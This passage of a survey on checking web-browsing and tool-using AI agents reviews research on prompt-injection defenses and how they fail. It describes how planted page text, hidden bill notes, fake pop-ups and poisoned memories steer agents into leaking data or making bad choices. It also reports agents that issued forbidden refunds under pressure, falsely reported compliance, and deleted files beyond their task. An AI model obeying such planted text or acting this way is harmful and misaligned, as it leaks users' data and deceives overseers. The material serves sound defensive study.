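All of this evidence comes from reviewing old posts on one platform. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from another social network, Bluesky, by giving models the platform's policy in increasing detail. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human labels. When two models with the same 177 rules disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers then judged which model had better support in the policy, and they agreed only a little more often than chance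 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So in a contested case, one auditor's citation of a rule is fairly weak evidence that the rule settles the matter.

### Applying the test to a browsing agent

O'Herlihy and Català studied only moderation and did not test their definition on browsing agents. When the definition is applied to these agents, the recorded history $h$ replaces the content, and the user's request $u$ and the operator's policies replace the rules. Precedents would be earlier actions that the operator has ruled on, though many operators won't have any. A web page is part of the history, so by default it can supply facts but not rules.

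The comparison with moderation isn't perfect. A moderator either removes a post or approves it, while an agent chooses among thousands of possible actions. The inverse check therefore needs a specific alternative, such as recommending the other cartridge. Moderators also leave up whatever the rules don't forbid. If agents were judged that way, emailing a stranger would be defensible whenever the operator had forgotten to forbid it. An action that sends, buys or deletes something should therefore be defensible only if the request supports it, just as a removal must be supported by a rule.

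If the ban on added premises were applied literally, nearly every click would fail, because users don't ask for steps like opening the second page of search results. To be usable, the rule has to allow ordinary steps towards the goal, though reviewers will sometimes disagree about which steps are ordinary. Typing the printer's model number into version C of the cartridge page should count as one.

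If the agent obeys the review in version A and emails the order history to a stranger, the email is at level 3. The agent's history shows that somebody wrote the instruction, but nothing in the request or the operator's policies authorizes the reviewer to instruct the agent. If the agent ignores the review and recommends the £14 cartridge, the recommendation is at level 1.

Version B, where the agent believes the false recall notice for the £14 cartridge and recommends the £24 one, is harder to grade. To get from the page to the recommendation, a reviewer needs the premise that the page's product information is reliable. The grade depends on whether the rules supply it:

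| Operator's rule | Grade for recommending the £24 cartridge |
|---|---|
| Treat the seller's product information as correct | Level 1 |
| No rule on the subject | Level 2: relying on the shop's page is reasonable, but so is mentioning the £14 cartridge with a warning |
| Confirm any recall with the maker (the agent didn't) | Level 3 |

The recall notice is false in both the first row and the last. The original example has no rule on the subject, so the recommendation is defensible even though the user pays £10 too much.

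### How defensible differs from correct, harmless and wanted

The action in Version B is defensible but incorrect. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which an airline customer asks to cancel a booking and mentions making it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, so some agents cancel the booking without looking up the date. If the customer is telling the truth, the result is correct, but the agent has skipped the check that would have justified the cancellation.

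To find such cases, the researchers turned the airline's policy into code, ran it for every change an agent made, and noted what information the code had to look up. They counted a near miss if the agent had not already retrieved that information. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of the runs in which agents changed a booking, even though the final database state was correct.

An indefensible action can be harmless. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a test in which an agent claimed that a gift card had a $200 balance, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The model checking the agent's actions accepted this without evidence from any tool. The booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low, so nothing changed. An agent that deletes a folder after the user requests and confirms it has acted defensibly, even if the deletion does serious harm because the folder held the only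 copy of a thesis.

Whether an action is defensible is also separate from whether the user wants it. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports policy violations in 71 of 570 successful training runs on the AgentDojo benchmark. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden action was the change that the user's task called for. An action can also be defensible but unwelcome, such as recommending a cartridge from a shop that the user dislikes but never mentioned.

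Defensibility is hardest to separate from causation. Suppose the shop's page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend the £14 cartridge, and the agent obeys. The injection caused the recommendation, but the user's request fully justifies it, so an auditor should pass it. Detecting the cause would take a different test, such as running the agent again without the hidden instruction. The user's own instruction can also cause an indefensible action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports customer service tests in which some agents gave in to customers who kept pushing and issued refunds that the airline's policy forbade.

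### Policies over paths and rubrics for logs

Kirgis and colleagues judge an agent by having a language model read the full log of a finished run with a written rubric. Their rubric for persuasion takes the model through several questions:

- Which policy applies?
- Did the user ask for something that the policy forbids, and press for it?
- Did the agent's final actions break the policy?
- Did the violation follow from the user's pressure?

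A run counts as giving in only if the agent broke a clear policy to satisfy a user who had pushed for it. An agent that cancels the wrong booking by mistake doesn't count, because the user didn't cause the error. The rubric therefore separates what the user wanted, what the policy allowed and what led to the action. On 13 airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two older models had similar overall scores.

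Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write policies as functions that a program can evaluate, ideally before an action runs. Each policy $j$ has the form

$$\pi_j(A, p, s, \Sigma) \in [0, 1],$$

where $A$ is the agent, $p$ is the path of steps it has taken so far, $s$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The path is there because many violations involve more than one step. Reading a customer database may be fine, and so may sending an email outside the company, but the second straight after the first could be a leak. Ordinary access controls typically ignore the path, so they can only allow or forbid each kind of action altogether.

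One of their example policies blocks outside actions by a high-risk agent unless the path contains a human's approval. Another scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. The total score for an action is

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j).$$

If 20 policies each give a harmless action a score of 5%, their combined score is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, which could be enough to block it. The formula assumes the policies are independent, but policies about similar risks won't be. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of policies can interact badly, and they report no experiments.

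*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) similarly argues for judging whole workflows, because a workflow can break a policy even when every step passes its own check. For example, an agent might make several purchases that are each below a spending limit but together exceed it.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by applying such policies to recorded runs. It describes two AgentDojo banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the run without an attack, the payment goes to a supplier whose account number is in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email.

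A policy that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks in GPT-4o's banking runs, but it also flagged 44.0% of clean runs. A policy that flagged only payments to accounts missing from earlier account data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of clean runs. There were only 25 clean runs, so the improvement is five fewer false alarms. But across all the models, the narrower policy removed 75 false alarms in 700 clean runs.

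Path policies and log rubrics have different weaknesses. Kaptein and colleagues require their functions to give the same output for the same input, so anyone with the record can reproduce a verdict. However, the functions cover only the violations somebody thought of. Emailing the order history in version A would score zero if no policy covered it. A model applying a rubric can judge whether the request supports the action, which is closer to the question of defensibility, but it will make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues used another rubric to find faulty benchmark tasks, humans judged only 66% of the tasks GPT-5 flagged to be faulty, and 73% of those Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged.

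Their human review also found that in nine of 50 tasks, the benchmark's answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. An agent that followed the policy could lose marks for it, much like the Reddit model when it approved posts that no written rule forbade.

### Why the verdict depends on the record

Whatever the method, a reviewer can judge an action only against the record it receives, and records often lack the information that would justify the action. Kekatos and colleagues also tried general policies such as "no payment without an earlier approval". These flagged 29.3% of clean AgentDojo runs, because none of the 6,899 runs they examined contains an approval. The AgentDojo user sends a single message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the user and agent converse throughout, 52.5% of runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes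 anything. The same change could therefore pass review in τ-bench and fail in AgentDojo.

How far a reviewer can trust the record also depends on who wrote it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long policy documents, found the agent's own report to be the least reliable part of a run. Agents often carried out a check that the policy required, acted against the result, and in some cases then reported that they had complied. A reviewer should therefore get the tool outputs along with the agent's account of them, although a browsing agent's tool outputs include pages written by strangers.

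If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, where the agent says that the maker has recalled the £14 cartridge, the recommendation of the £24 cartridge seems to follow directly. If the reviewer also sees the page, they can tell that the claim comes from a shop with a more expensive cartridge to sell. If the agent had also opened the maker's list of recalls, and the log included it, the reviewer would find no recall there and should judge the same recommendation indefensible.

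## How actions are checked against the user's request

Before an agent carries out an action, an action check has to test whether using this tool, with these arguments, at this moment, serves the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a reply to a colleague and send it once the user has approved it. The check should let the agent send the reply to the colleague only after that approval, and should never let it send the reply to anyone else.

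A content detector can't check whether an action matches the user's request, because it doesn't receive the action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a check on a high-impact tool can examine: whether the agent may use the tool, whether the user intended such an action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive values came from trusted sources, and whether the action breaks a policy.

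### Before the action and after the task

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, describe the check and the audit in the same notation. Let $u$ be the user's request, $\mathcal{T}$ the available tools, $a_i$ the agent's $i$-th action and $o_i$ its result. An audit of a finished run with $L$ steps receives

$$(u, \mathcal{T}, \{(a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_L, o_L)\}),$$

while a check at step $t$ receives

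$$(u, \mathcal{T}, \{(a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\}, a_t).$$

The check happens before the action's effects and the agent's next steps are known. If an agent looking for a printer cartridge opens the user's order history, it may be finding out which printer the user owns, or it may be about to email the history to a stranger. An auditor can tell which by reading the agent's later actions, but the check has to be made before they happen. If the agent does propose the email, that action is checked too.

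A model that is good at auditing finished runs may be poor at checking individual actions. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard model called AgentDoG, which averaged 74.1% accuracy on three sets of finished runs and 52.5% on two sets of single steps. TS-Guard, a model built to judge single steps, averaged 71.5% on the finished runs and 84.0% on the single steps. These gaps probably overstate the difference between the two tasks, because the test sets differ in more than timing and TS-Guard's developers also created the single-step tests.

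To train their own guard, the researchers generated runs that were identical up to one risky step. In one version the agent takes the risky action, in another it declines, and in a third it finds a safe way to continue. They also generated harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. The method resembles BrowseSafe-Guard's training on pairs of pages, except that here the context stays the same and the action changes.

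### Comparing the action with the request

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, compare each action with a list that a model writes before the agent has read anything:

1. A planner, which is a separate call to a language model, receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It returns a set of reference actions, each consisting of a tool and its arguments.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a program looks for it in the set. An exact match runs immediately.
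3. If the tool isn't in the set at all, the program blocks the action.
4. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a second model, the intent verifier, decides whether the difference matters. It receives the request, the reference actions, the proposed action and the agent's stated reasoning.

The fourth step is needed because two models rarely write arguments identically. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek". When the researchers blocked everything except exact matches, the false-positive rate was 27% in one half of their test and 38% in the other. The intent verifier reduced these rates to about 1% and 3%.

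In version A of the cartridge page, a review tells AI assistants to email the user's order history to a stranger. Suppose the agent has separate tools for searching, opening pages and sending email. From the request for a cheap cartridge, the planner might list a search and a visit to a shop. If the agent follows the review and proposes the email, the program blocks it because the email tool isn't in the planner's set. The review's wording can't change that set because the planner never received the review.

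Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, do without a plan. A separate model puts each proposed tool call through three checks in order:

- **Suitability:** do the operator's instructions allow this assistant to use this tool?
- **Taint:** does the goal of the action follow from the user's request, or from a legitimate step towards it? Forwarding messages fails if the user only wanted a summary.
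- **Integrity:** do the arguments match the people, targets and limits that the user named or the task has established? An email to the wrong recipient fails here even if the user did want an email sent.

The suitability check mostly protects against users who try to misuse the assistant, a threat Ying and colleagues also tested. The taint and integrity checks do more to stop injections in outside content. These injections succeeded in 13.33% of cases without the taint check and 8.89% without the integrity check, compared with less than 2% for the full system.

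If a call fails, the agent is told in a note which check it failed, why, what to avoid and what the user's goal is. The agent then proposes one revised action, which runs without another check. Allowing up to three rounds of correction left the attack success rate unchanged and nearly doubled the time. The note helps agents finish users' tasks. With outside injections present, agents completed 66.67% of the tasks when they could correct themselves and only 13.33% when the system just blocked the failed call.

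### Looking for the cause of the action

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask why the agent proposed an action. They argue that in an ordinary task the user's request is the main reason for the action and the pages supply the details, while in an attack the page also supplies the reason.

Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the agent proposes the tool call $c$ after reading the pages as they are. Let $p_0(c)$ be the probability if the pages could still supply facts but could no longer steer the agent. The control effect of the pages on the call is

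$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c).$$

If the probability of a call falls from 60% to 0.1% without the steering, the control effect is $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$, and the page is plainly responsible. If it falls from 60% to 55%, the control effect is about 0.09. Nobody can calculate this exactly, since commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities and no known procedure removes all steering while keeping all the facts. AttriGuard approximates it by running each step twice:

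1. A language model rewrites everything the agent's tools have returned. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should go out. A stricter setting also removes reasons and prerequisites.
2. The agent gets the same request and the same record of its earlier actions, but with the rewritten results, and again proposes what to do next. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
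3. If the second run includes the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it includes the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides, based on the user's task and the calls from both runs. If the tool doesn't appear, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the comparison, because rewriting can lose details that the agent needs, such as an exact name or amount. When He and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-4.1 mini only the rewritten text, it completed 61.76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.59% under AttriGuard.

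*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the passage that led to an agent's action.

While the agent is opening the shop's page, it also predicts one to three tools that it may need next, such as the search tool. It then reads the review and proposes sending an email. An unexpected tool isn't enough for ActGuard to block the action, because agents often have good reasons to change course. Instead, ActGuard cuts everything the tools have returned into chunks of 80–180 characters and retrieves the five most closely related to the proposed email. It scores each chunk $s$ by how much the email tool's lead over the likeliest predicted tool depends on it:

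$$\Delta(s) = \big[\ell(f) - \ell_{-s}(f)\big] - \big[\ell(g) - \ell_{-s}(g)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the proposed tool and $g$ is the most likely predicted tool. The term $\ell$ is a tool's log-probability per token given the full history, and $\ell_{-s}$ is the same quantity with the chunk masked. These probabilities come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

Suppose that masking the review lowers the email tool's value from −0.5 to −3.0 and raises the search tool's from −2.0 to −0.7. The score is then $2.5 - (-1.3) = 3.8$. A chunk about delivery times would score close to zero. ActGuard sends chunks that score above zero to a verifier, another language model, along with the surrounding text, the user's request and the proposed email. The verifier should recognise the review as an injection. ActGuard then masks the review and the agent proposes a new action, which goes through the same process.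 The agent can now recommend the £14 cartridge, and it still has the rest of the page.

When the agent uses a tool that it predicted, ActGuard checks the arguments instead. It searches the earlier results for the source of an address, account number or command and sends the passages it finds to the verifier. This was the most important part for security. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5% in one group of everyday tasks.

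### What the tests found

The table gives attack success and the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

| Design | Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success, without → with the check | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with the check |
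|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent, DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.8% → 0% | Not reported (false-positive rate 1.49%) |
| AgentVisor | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.14% → 0.69% | 85% → 85% |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.99% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% |
| | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.11% → 0% | 59.78% → 54.35% |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 51.07% → 2.14% | 46.67% → 48.33% |
| | AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.36% → 0% | 70% → 60% |

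The attack figures for AgentVisor and AttriGuard are for injections that pose as an important message from the user. These were among the most effective injections in both papers.

The results don't show which design is best, because the agents, benchmarks and attacks differ. Gong and Deng also made their agent unusually easy to attack by instructing it to execute any command in a tool's output. This was a reasonable way to keep the model's own caution from hiding the effect of the defense, but it makes the drop from 72.8% weak evidence about ordinary agents. The benchmark may also partly explain the zero. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably call a tool that the user's request gives no reason to use, and PlanGuard works best against attacks of that kind.

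Some of the gains on ordinary tasks probably have little to do with checking actions. Under ActGuard's instructions, the agent must keep using tools until the task is complete. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 26.67% of AgentDyn's tasks with ActGuard and 5% without it.

The DeepSeek V4 Flash result better shows how much a check can reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. Without ActGuard, the agent already resisted nearly 95% of the attacks. ActGuard stopped the rest, but the agent completed 36 of the 60 ordinary tasks, down from 42.

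Checks also take time. AgentVisor increased the average time for an ordinary task from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds. ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds, and AttriGuard nearly tripled it for both models in the table. He et al. measured AttriGuard's delay during attacks, so these ratios aren't directly comparable.

Checkers can be misled too, so one that stops fixed attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with adaptive attacks on 61 cases, allowing 200 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B, and in 25% to 82% of cases against the other defenses tested. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a specific website, which could look like a way to find information for the user. Browsing agents visit websites routinely, so this weakness may matter more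 for them than one would expect from so few successful attacks.

None of these benchmarks measures how well the designs would work in a browser. Their agents had tools with specific names and purposes, such as one for sending email, but a browsing agent can send an email by clicking and typing on a website. Almost every task needs clicks, so PlanGuard's rule against unlisted tools would rarely block anything. Its planner also couldn't list "click element 1582" before the page had loaded. Any checker would have to work out what the element does, most obviously from its label on the page, which a stranger may have written.

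### What the checker should receive

A checker that never receives a page's text can't follow instructions in it, but it may also lack facts it needs. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit with the example request "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can infer from this request that the agent should make a payment, but not the correct amount or account.

*ARGUS* describes an attack in which the user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill contains a hidden note telling the reader to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. Both payments use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools allows both. Treating everything the agent reads as data doesn't work either, because some users ask the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, such as "do what Alice asked in her email".

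In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measured the drawbacks of keeping a checker away from page text. A model turns the request and the list of tools into a graph of permitted steps, with limits on their arguments and order, and a program compares each call with the graph. Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of an older GPT-4o agent on 76 tasks. The full system reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of ordinary tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and the rules about order caused the most trouble.

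A looser version dropped the order rules and let the agent read the user's own files and messages without a check. It flagged 27.6% of ordinary tasks. Shavit then had a reasoning model review the flagged calls, which lowered this to 21.1% without releasing any harmful calls. The reviewer received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the tools' outputs. It released only about a quarter of the harmless calls it reviewed, probably in part because the reasons for many of them were in those outputs.

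These figures assume that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to do the same harm. In a live pilot with a current agent, no attacks succeeded even without the check, so the pilot couldn't show how much protection the check adds. Shavit's exception for harmless reads would help a browsing agent less, because it doesn't cover opening web pages, whose addresses can carry data to whoever runs the site.

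In practice, the four designs differ in how much page content reaches the checker and in what form:

| Design | Page content that can reach the checker |
|---|---|
| PlanGuard | None for the planner; for the intent verifier, whatever the agent has carried into its arguments or reasoning |
| AgentVisor | Short summaries of earlier tool results, without the raw text |
| AttriGuard | All of it for the model that rewrites the results; only the tool calls for the judge |
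| ActGuard | The earlier tool results, with the suspect passages marked |

ActGuard's verifier has the facts that PlanGuard's planner lacks. In an example from its instructions, the user asks to pay a bill. A passage naming the account to pay is harmless, but one ordering a transfer to another account before the agent answers is an injection. *ARGUS* also reads the content. It marks each passage as benign or anomalous, then checks whether the benign passages alone support the action and whether the action stays within limits taken from the user's request. On 320 attacks written for tasks that depend on what the agent reads, this reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks.

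Reading the content doesn't help when the user has left the whole decision to whoever writes it. If the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, an item the attacker adds looks just like a real one. He et al. treat such cases as outside AttriGuard's scope and excluded them from their tests, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes.

A checker that reads pages also has to decide which passages to trust, as a content detector does. ActGuard's verifier is in effect a content detector that receives the user's request and the proposed action along with the text. The proposed action narrows the search, which should make the verifier's task easier than searching a whole page. But if the verifier finds no injection, the action runs even if nothing in the request supports it.

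AttriGuard has a similar gap. Its judge is told to treat any action that the agent also proposes in the second run as harmless, so a mistake that the agent makes in both runs will pass. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, Llama 3.3 70B answered about half of the emails when the user wanted only a summary. It would probably propose many of the same replies after AttriGuard had rewritten the emails. PlanGuard would be more likely to block those replies, because a plan for summarising emails doesn't need a tool for sending email.

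## How a harmful page can affect an agent whose actions pass review

An action check can approve what an attacker wanted even if it has the user's request, the rules and every page the agent has read, and makes no errors in reasoning. A more capable checker wouldn't fully solve this, because a review tests whether an action follows from the record, and the attacker may have written part of that record.

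### Correct reasoning from false facts

The argument has three premises:

1. A review takes the recorded facts as given. It tests whether the action $a$ follows from the request $u$, the rules $R$ and the history $h$, but not whether $h$ is true.
2. Whoever writes a page can change $h$ without changing $u$ or $R$.
3. An action can follow correctly from false facts.

It follows that even a review without errors can pass an action that an attack caused.

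The first premise is the most open to doubt. It comes from O'Herlihy and Català's definition, which bans added premises. A reviewer therefore can't reason that a shop has probably lied because it has a more expensive cartridge to sell, unless a rule allows for that doubt. Operators can write such rules, but only for the lies they foresee. The other two premises are hard to dispute, since browsing agents have to read strangers' pages and a valid argument can start from a false statement.

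Version B of the cartridge page shows how this works. Suppose the operator reviews the agent's answers as well as its tool calls. Let $h_0$ be the record after the agent reads an honest page, where both cartridges fit and cost £14 and £24. Let $h_1$ be the same record with the false notice that the maker has recalled the £14 one. If $a$ is a recommendation of the £24 cartridge, then

$$V(a; u, R, h_0) = \text{block}, \qquad V(a; u, R, h_1) = \text{pass}.$$

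Both verdicts are right. The user asked for the cheapest cartridge that fits, and the £24 cartridge is plainly not that one in $h_0$ but appears to be in $h_1$. The request and the rules are the same in both cases, so the false notice alone changed the verdict from block to pass.

The argument shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It doesn't apply to a lie that something else in the record contradicts, because a careful reviewer could notice the conflict.

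### Overreach on a clean page

An agent can also exceed its user's request on a page that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have studied this most closely in coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup holding the only copy of a live system's passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five and still passed the test's success check, because the junk was gone.

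A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports results from about 7,500 runs on 500 harmless tasks of this kind. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out its permissions. Without that statement, it overreached in 17.1% of runs. The survey suggests that the agent relied on the stated permissions instead of inferring limits from the task. Users of browsing agents rarely state permissions, though the rate for a coding agent may not apply to browsing agents.

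An agent can complete its task and overreach in the same run, so *SNARE* (2026) scores the two separately. In one of its runs, an agent asked to work on a database read a settings file outside its task and copied the address of the live database into its own work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a scripted day in which an assistant phones the airport when the user's tasks don't call for it (action overreach) and reads the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget (data overreach).

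The cartridge example can therefore produce all four combinations:

| | Defensible action | Indefensible action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest page | The agent recommends the £14 cartridge | The agent buys the £14 cartridge, though the user only asked it to find one |
| Harmful page | Version B: the agent recommends the £24 cartridge | Version A: the agent emails the user's order history to a stranger |

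Judging the page doesn't settle the judgment of the agent's action, or vice versa, but the two results are probably correlated, since an agent that has just read an injection is more likely to do something indefensible. An operator can treat a flag on the page as a reason to check the next action more closely, but not as proof that the action is wrong.

### False answers and steered choices

The simplest way around an action check is to manipulate the agent's answer instead of its actions. OpenAI's page on prompt injections gives the example of an agent that researches apartments and recommends a worse listing because of text planted on a page. The agent has only read pages and replied to its user, so checking its tool calls would reveal nothing suspicious. Attackers also achieve goals that involve only the answer more often than goals that require changing state. Reviewing the answer would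 help if the answer contradicted the record, but in Version B the two agree.

An attacker can also steer an agent among actions that its user or operator has already approved. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In the agent built for the paper, as in PlanGuard, one model plans before it receives anything from the screen. A second model answers questions about the screen, such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and a program uses the answers to choose a branch of the plan.

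An attacker can't add a step to the approved plan but can still influence the answers the plan relies on. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie pop-up. The plan already includes a branch for dismissing cookie pop-ups, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site while taking only approved actions.

Plans for operating a computer give an attacker many such opportunities, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for plans in AgentDojo, where agents use tools with fixed purposes.

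In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested such attacks on their benchmark of 101 tasks, which range from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dose. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that planned first. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave little protection against false data. Both agents used a small model to read the screen, so a stronger model might do better.

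They then built COBRA, which attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads any page. The limits cover the sites the agent may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may send. A program checks every outgoing web request and tool call against these limits. It checks requests instead of clicks because the effect of a click can't be determined from the click alone. If a task needs a critical value, such as an account number, that neither the user nor an approved source can provide, COBRA asks the user. No attack succeeded against the full system.

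The benchmark behind that zero counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. A system that enforces correct limits perfectly would always score zero, even if an attack got the agent to pick the worse of two permitted options. In Version B, for example, a £30 price limit allows both cartridges. An operator could forbid page data from influencing the choice, but then the agent couldn't compare prices, because honest prices are also written by strangers.

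### Information that crosses between sites

Some attacks exploit what the agent can read. Under the same-origin policy in browsers, a script from one origin can't read content from another. A page's origin is its scheme (such as https), host name and port. Users can still move information between sites, for example by copying an account number from one tab to another, and so can an agent with the user's view of the browser.

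In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers and browser assistants in January and February 2026. They built test pages that displayed a second site inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet could all read the second site's content and type into pages. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode did neither, although Copilot read other open tabs without asking the user's permission.

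An agent that can read content from different sites and type text can carry data from one site to another. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, a malicious page displays a sensitive site in a frame. The page also contains an instruction to include the frame's content in any summary and type the summary into a form, which submits automatically. When the user asks for a summary, the attacker receives the frame's content. Conversely, a malicious advertisement can steal content from the page around it.

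The researchers carried out both versions of the attack on Atlas. The other three products met its conditions, but the simple injections they tried on those products failed. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The study is therefore better evidence of what a successful injection could reach than of how often one succeeds. Its main conclusion is that in these products, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

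In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on a page with private details, such as a pharmacy or airline account, and then visit a second site with an injection asking for those details. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, wrote them into the attacker's Google form in 29 of 30 runs and leaked them in 70 of 120 runs on X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit. Forms may have worked best because they normally ask for information. A reviewer would also find a leak through a form harder to recognise, since typing personal details is an ordinary step when the user has asked the agent to fill one in.

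An agent can leak private data even when there is no attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues also asked an open-source browser, BrowserOS, to summarise a whole page and write the summary into a text box on the same page. The page displayed another site in a frame, and the agent copied that site's private data into the box in every run, with each of three models. Because the request covered the whole page, a reviewer could find the action defensible. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other with no injection.

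An agent can disclose information just by opening a web address. If the address ends with the user's order number, the site's owner receives the number before the page has loaded. A check that treats opening a page as harmless reading will miss this. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks the addresses that ChatGPT is about to open for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it blocks the request or asks the user.

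### Text that acts in a later session

Many agents store notes to reuse facts and preferences across sessions, and a planted sentence can end up among those notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every invoice from then on.

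The researchers tested five memory systems on sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker could add text to one tool result in the first session and had no further influence. After each session, the memory system stored information likely to be useful, and before the next session it retrieved information likely to be relevant. The researchers first used fixed attack text, then had a language model improve it through trial runs against each memory system. The table shows results for 93 sequences per system, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

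| Memory system | Fixed text: worked in a later session | Improved text: worked in the first session | Improved text: worked in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 19% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 25% | 67% |
| Letta | 17% | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 4% | 30% |

With Mem0, the improved text worked straight away in 9 of the 93 sequences, and in 37 it worked in a later session. An operator who tested only the first session would conclude that the agent nearly always resisted the attack.

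The systems differ partly in what they retrieve. Four of the five stored some form of the planted text almost every time. Graphiti retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks, because it returns short facts about how things are related instead of the original passages. An agent that obeys the planted text may also save a record of doing so, and Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records could make the instruction look like an established practice.

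Older, harmless memories weakened the attacks. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, planted text affected no later tasks in Letta. With Memora, it still worked at least once in 45% of sequences, though on only about 5% of individual tasks. New users, whose agents have stored little, may therefore be at greater risk.

Yang and colleagues didn't test an action check, but attacks through memory should be particularly hard for one to catch. In Version B, the page changes only the facts, whereas a false preference stored in memory also changes what the user appears to want. Sending the invoice to a stranger then appears to follow from the user's own instructions, a stronger justification than any web page could provide. A content detector that examines only the current page would also miss the attack, because the agent read the harmful text days ago.

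*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) also notes that agents receive memory as trusted context. Other attacks make planted memories harder to notice. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies believable misinformation that causes no visible change when the agent first reads it, and *MemVenom* (2026) studies memories that stay inactive until a later page triggers them.

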